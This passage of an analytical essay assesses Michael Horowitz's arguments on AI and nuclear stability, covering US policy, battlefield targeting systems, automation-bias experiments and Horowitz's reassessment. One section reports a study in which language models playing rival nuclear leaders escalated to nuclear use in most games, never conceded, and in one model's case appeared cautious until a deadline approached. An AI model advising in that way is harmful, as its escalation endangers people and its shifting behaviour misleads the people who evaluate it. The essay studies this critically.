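The launch pledge moved toward policy through the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up under Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. In March 2021 the commission urged the United States to affirm publicly that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. Horowitz and Scharre had both consulted for the commission. On the CNAS panel that week, Horowitz said he was pleased that the commission's report included some of their ideas on confidence-building measures, but noted that the commission had done its own research. He called the nuclear pledge "good strategy" because the United States trusted its ability to retaliate, so it had little reason to risk letting machines authorize a launch, and a public promise might put at least a little pressure on others.

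Horowitz joined the Pentagon in 2022. That July, the United States, Britain and France set out their position on AI and nuclear weapons in a joint paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In its Nuclear Posture Review that October, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise beyond the person who gives the order to people in Stanislav Petrov's position, who tell leaders whether an attack is under way. The commitment limits autonomy but sets no minimum time for the human to think, and foreign governments cannot check it.

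In January 2023 the Pentagon revised Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. Scharre had led the working group that drafted the 2012 original. The directive permits autonomous weapons but requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review many new systems before development and again before fielding. These reviews are meant to address brittle software and loss of control. The directive is public, which somewhat reduces uncertainty about US intentions, but outsiders cannot see whether a given review was strict.

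The following month the State Department launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It asks governments to test military AI, train the people who use it to guard against automation bias, and keep the ability to switch systems off. Horowitz describes it as an existing confidence-building measure and counts sixty endorsers. China and Russia have not endorsed it. The declaration is not binding and has no inspectors. The first version also called for human control over nuclear use, but the version governments endorsed that November left this out.

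China accepted a form of the nuclear pledge a year later, in November 2024, when Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement is narrower than the American promise of 2022, because a country could honor it while letting software alone decide what information its leader sees. Neither government can verify the other's compliance, but Horowitz takes the agreement as evidence that the two share an interest in avoiding accidental war.

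It is hard to say how much of this was Horowitz's doing. The directive is the clearest case, since he ran the Pentagon office for emerging capabilities policy and publicly explained the revision when it came out. Posture reviews and summit statements are the work of many people and do not name their writers. He could have contributed to them through his job, but holding it is not evidence that he wrote them. Others, including the commission, also supported the ideas.

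### Where governments stood in late 2026

The Pentagon had shifted its emphasis toward speed. In an AI strategy of January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not fully do what its users intend. A rival that reads this has more reason to hurry. Horowitz and Scharre had hoped public commitments to testing would relieve that pressure.

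Broader diplomacy was losing the support of the largest military powers. The Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023. At the summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final declaration, and the United States and China did not. An expert commission that grew out of the summits had proposed legally binding limits on AI in nuclear command. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly passed a non-binding resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, but in late 2025 the United States voted against a successor. *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (Kritski and Almeida, 2026) reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, was still calling for a ban on "killer robots" in the summer of 2026.

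Kritski and Almeida write that US and Chinese officials resumed discussions on AI in May 2026. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios (September 2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. This is the closest that governments have come to the hotline Horowitz proposed. It could reduce uncertainty after an accident, and each side can at least tell whether the other answers. But an "AI incident" might mean a runaway commercial model or a drone collision, and a hotline is less useful when the two sides have no agreed rules for judging an incident.

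Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Such a commitment would cover conventional war, where Horowitz had seen the larger danger, and go well beyond the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons. But Voice of America (November 2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found no such commitment in any written statement released after the talks. Without a text, the two militaries have no shared definition of "involved", which could mean anything from choosing each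 target to switching on a swarm.

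## How the concerns fared, 2022 to 2026

Horowitz's main worry was a crisis between nuclear powers, but most of the evidence since 2022 comes from other settings. Armed forces have used AI to help find targets in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran. India and Pakistan, both nuclear powers, fought for four days in 2025. Researchers have also run experiments on people and on language models.

### Targeting in Iran, Gaza and Ukraine

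The clearest evidence on speed comes from the Maven Smart System, a US targeting tool, named after Project Maven, that combines image recognition with other battlefield data. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq War. In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used it to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Citing March reporting by Bloomberg, Kahn and colleagues call such tools a key part of how the United States could attack thousands of targets in a short time.

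This supports the first half of Horowitz's argument about speed, that many small gains add up to a faster campaign. The second half is that a nuclear-armed state facing such a campaign would adopt riskier launch policies. The war could not test that, because Iran had no nuclear weapons. But other governments were watching, and one that already doubted its forces would survive a first strike might conclude that it had less time than planned.

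In Gaza, Israel used two systems called Gospel and Lavender to recommend targets and search databases of suspected combatants. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that officers had only seconds to check each of Lavender's suggestions were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence commanders required before a strike. If they are right, automation bias was not the main problem. A commander who accepts less certain identifications will get more targets and more mistakes, however carefully each analyst checks, and requiring a human to approve every strike does not change this.

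The most visible change in Ukraine has been cheap drones. Horowitz calls the trend "precise mass", meaning that almost any country, and some militant groups, can now make large numbers of weapons that hit what they aim at. In *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, a late 2025 interview with the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, he gives the example of Yemen's Houthi movement, which fired drones costing $20,000 to $50,000 at American ships in the Red Sea. The US Navy shot them down with missiles costing $2 million. His 2018 claim that others would get a chance to disrupt American superiority has therefore held up fairly well, though AI was only part of the reason, since, as he points out, launching a precision weapon doesn't require ChatGPT.

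Radio jamming is pushing both sides in Ukraine toward more autonomy. Some drones can lock onto a target a pilot has picked and fly the last stretch alone. A person still selects the target, so these are not autonomous weapon systems in the sense used here. There is no well-documented case of two hostile swarms starting a war by reacting to each other, which is what Altmann and Sauer feared most.

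### India and Pakistan in May 2025

The India-Pakistan clash comes closer to the kind of crisis Horowitz had in mind. In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and on May 7 struck sites in Pakistan and Pakistan-administered Kashmir. Both countries then sent far more drones across the border than they ever had before. India said Pakistan had launched 300 to 400 in a single night, and Pakistan said it had shot down dozens of Israeli-made Harop drones. By May 10 the two were firing missiles at each other's air bases, and they agreed to a ceasefire that day.

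AI's role is much harder to establish. A Harop can home in on a radar's signal without a pilot, but weapons could do that long before modern machine learning. Indian officers have since said that AI helped them process intelligence. There is no public evidence that software decided when to escalate, or that either government felt it had to respond at machine speed. Leaders chose to escalate the fighting in steps over several days.

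Drones may have helped contain the clash, because they let each side retaliate without risking a pilot's death or capture. But they may also have made it easier to start retaliating. A government that sees hundreds of drones coming can't easily tell a limited reprisal from an attempt to expose its air defenses before a larger attack. One short clash isn't enough to show which effect is stronger, and its quick end is weak evidence that the next clash will also end quickly.

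### Who trusts the machine too much

Automation bias is hard to find in combat records because nobody knows what an operator would have decided without the machine. In an experiment, researchers can compare the decision before and after the advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, did this with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, they then received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

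Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated chance of switching an answer after AI advice was 20 percent for people with the least background, 25 percent for those in the middle and 16 percent for those at the top of the scale. They compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their grasp of a subject. People who know a little about AI trust it too readily, without the wariness of those who know nothing about it.

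The curve is suggestive, but I would not put much weight on its reassuring end.

Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both factual questions about AI correctly, which left few people near the top of the scale. Switching also doesn't always indicate bias, because a person who accepts a correct suggestion switches too.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the 2022 survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 percent. The estimates were 8.3 and 18.2 percent after counting only trials in which the AI was wrong and adjusting for differences such as skill at the task. The cadets switched in 8.5 percent of trials when the adviser was well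 tested and 4.6 percent when it wasn't, while testing made little difference to how often the civilians switched.

That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that military training caused the difference. The cadets took the survey three years later, after ChatGPT had made AI familiar, and the civilians came from nine countries.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would make distrust the more common mistake. This figure looks doubtful because they write that they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but their total seems to include trials in which the AI agreed. With 236 cadets playing five easy rounds each, 44 percent of them with an AI adviser, there would be 519 trials in all, and they report 516. If so, anyone who sensibly kept a correct answer was counted as rejecting good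 advice.

Distrust of automated systems can kill, whatever its true rate. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress. Surveys cannot reproduce that stress, or the position of an officer deciding whether a nuclear attack is under way.

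### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Governments might also consult language models during a crisis, so the models' recommendations matter. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

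At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear option, and a rule that simulated accidents raised it to the maximum. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession. When one side made a nuclear move, its opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time.

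GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all of them, but it won 75 percent of the games with one, often by escalating sharply near the end. This resembles Horowitz's concern that leaders who expect a final defeat will see waiting as the worse choice. The result doesn't test the effects of machine speed, though, because the deadline limited the number of turns, not the time to think.

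The rules explain some of the aggression. Whichever side escalated further in a turn gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a side with enough territory won. The game counted mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war in the same turn. A player trying to win therefore had good reason to escalate and almost none to concede. Real leaders have to live with the results, and they have allies, advisers and voters. Payne also acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions and that newer models may behave differently.

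So the study is weak evidence about what governments would do, but better evidence about the models as advisers. A military that tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have judged it cautious and not discovered the mistake until time was running out.

### Horowitz's reassessment

Horowitz returned to the question in spring 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. He concludes that there is still too little evidence for an empirical verdict, since militaries have barely begun to put modern AI into nuclear systems. He suggests that the pessimists and the optimists could both be right, at different times, because trust in a technology tends to pass through three stages:

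- **Overconfidence.** People expect more of a new technology than it can do. Automation bias is most likely in this stage, and Horowitz thinks the danger to stability is greatest.
- **A trust gap.** The technology improves, but accidents or disappointments have made people wary. Union generals in the American Civil War preferred familiar muzzle-loading guns when better rifles were available. A warning officer in this stage might ignore software that had correctly spotted a false alarm.
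- **Calibration.** With experience, people come to trust the technology about as much as it deserves.

Horowitz concedes that a little too much distrust might be useful in attack warning, as a guard against automation bias. He also calls the model notional and says that accidents could set adoption back.

A bigger problem is that calibration requires a technology that behaves consistently. Developers replace their leading models every few months, and Payne's results suggest that a single model can behave very differently when the situation changes. An officer who has learned one system's faults may be overconfident about its replacement.

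### Why he is not more worried

Horowitz's central prediction is still that the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability, the less reason it has to take risks with nuclear AI. He thinks North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might be more tempted than other states.

One of Horowitz's two main reasons to expect restraint is that leaders like control. He draws on the political scientist Dan Reiter, who argues that leaders avoid commitments that would keep them from backing out of a conflict. A leader who let software decide on a launch would give up that option. But according to Payne, Horowitz's own experimental work in *Out of the Loop Again* indicates that giving up control may make a nuclear threat more credible, as in the game of chicken.

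The other reason is that nuclear forces remain hard to destroy. Drones and fast software might find a truck that carries missiles, but the attacker also has to pass on its position and hit it before it moves. A truck going 40 kilometers an hour can travel ten kilometers during a missile's 15-minute flight. The attacker would also have to hit every launcher at about the same time, as with a submarine fleet. Submarines are somewhat easier to find in chokepoints, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, but watching even those would take a very large number of sensors and better batteries.

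Horowitz says the risk would grow if AI and these related technologies advanced faster than most experts expect. AI has done so. In a 2017 survey he cites, the average researcher expected AI to take about 45 years to do mathematical research, but it was already doing so in 2026. Batteries and underwater communication have advanced more slowly, which is probably a better reason for confidence in submarines than any forecast about algorithms.

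### Autocracies and Poseidon

Horowitz worries more about autocracies than democracies. An autocrat who doesn't trust his officers has a reason to replace them with software, since software won't refuse an order or join a coup. In *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, a Texas National Security Review interview about the article, he says this applies to nuclear weapons too. An autocrat might want fewer people between himself and a launch.

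This is in some tension with his point about control. Software that carries out a leader's orders gives him more control, but he loses control if it decides for him. An autocrat could therefore want a great deal of automation and still insist on making the final decision. That would satisfy a pledge of human control but remove people like Petrov.

Horowitz's main example of a government willing to take such risks is Russia, because of Poseidon, an uncrewed, nuclear-armed underwater vehicle that Putin described in 2018. It is closer to a torpedo than a submarine, and in theory Russia could leave it near the US coast for years. In his article, Horowitz calls its existence and readiness disputed, though in the interview he mentions public reports of at least one test. Putin announced a test in October 2025.

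Poseidon suits a state that fears losing its other nuclear forces, and it might make Russia feel safer. The danger is that Russia might have little control over it. Radio barely penetrates seawater and the weapon would have no crew, so a commander could struggle to recall it or find out that it had malfunctioned.

### The objections he raises himself

In the interview, Horowitz gives two ways he could be wrong. One is that militaries may add AI to nuclear systems in many small pieces, each fairly reliable, that interact in ways nobody can track. He thinks some of this is inevitable, because nuclear command relies partly on the same sensors as conventional forces. Suppose a warning depends on ten tools, each right 99 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. At least one tool will be wrong almost 10 percent of the time. Tools that share data may also fail together, so that several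 seem to confirm the same mistake. Neither testing each tool separately nor pledging to keep a human in charge of launches would reveal this.

His other objection is a fundamental one, that perhaps only the United States has a second strike it can fully rely on. Russia and China have worried for decades about an American attack on their leaders and forces, and Horowitz thinks this partly explains China's nuclear buildup. If AI makes American conventional forces fast and accurate enough, every nuclear power except the United States and perhaps Britain and France might be tempted to adopt launch on warning or pre-delegate launch authority.

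That would make a reassuring theory worrying without changing its logic. It would also mean that American restraint with nuclear AI does little to reassure Moscow or Beijing, because what they fear is American conventional power. The campaign in Iran more likely increased that fear than reduced it.

Horowitz nevertheless wants the Pentagon to move faster. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that he would grade the Pentagon's adoption of new technology between a C+ and a B-. While in government, he worked on Replicator, a program to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems by August 2025, and argued for ten times its funding. He told the Texas National Security Review that the Pentagon had been slow to expand uses of AI that had proved effective, "whether in the nuclear realm or not". He thinks AI should be compared with the people who did the job before it, because tired people also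 make mistakes.

This is consistent with his fear of overconfidence as long as "proven" means meeting a strict standard. The Pentagon can apply such a standard to logistics software by counting late deliveries before and after adopting it. It can also count false alarms from software that warns of a nuclear attack, but it can't measure how many attacks the software would miss because it has no real attacks to test it on.
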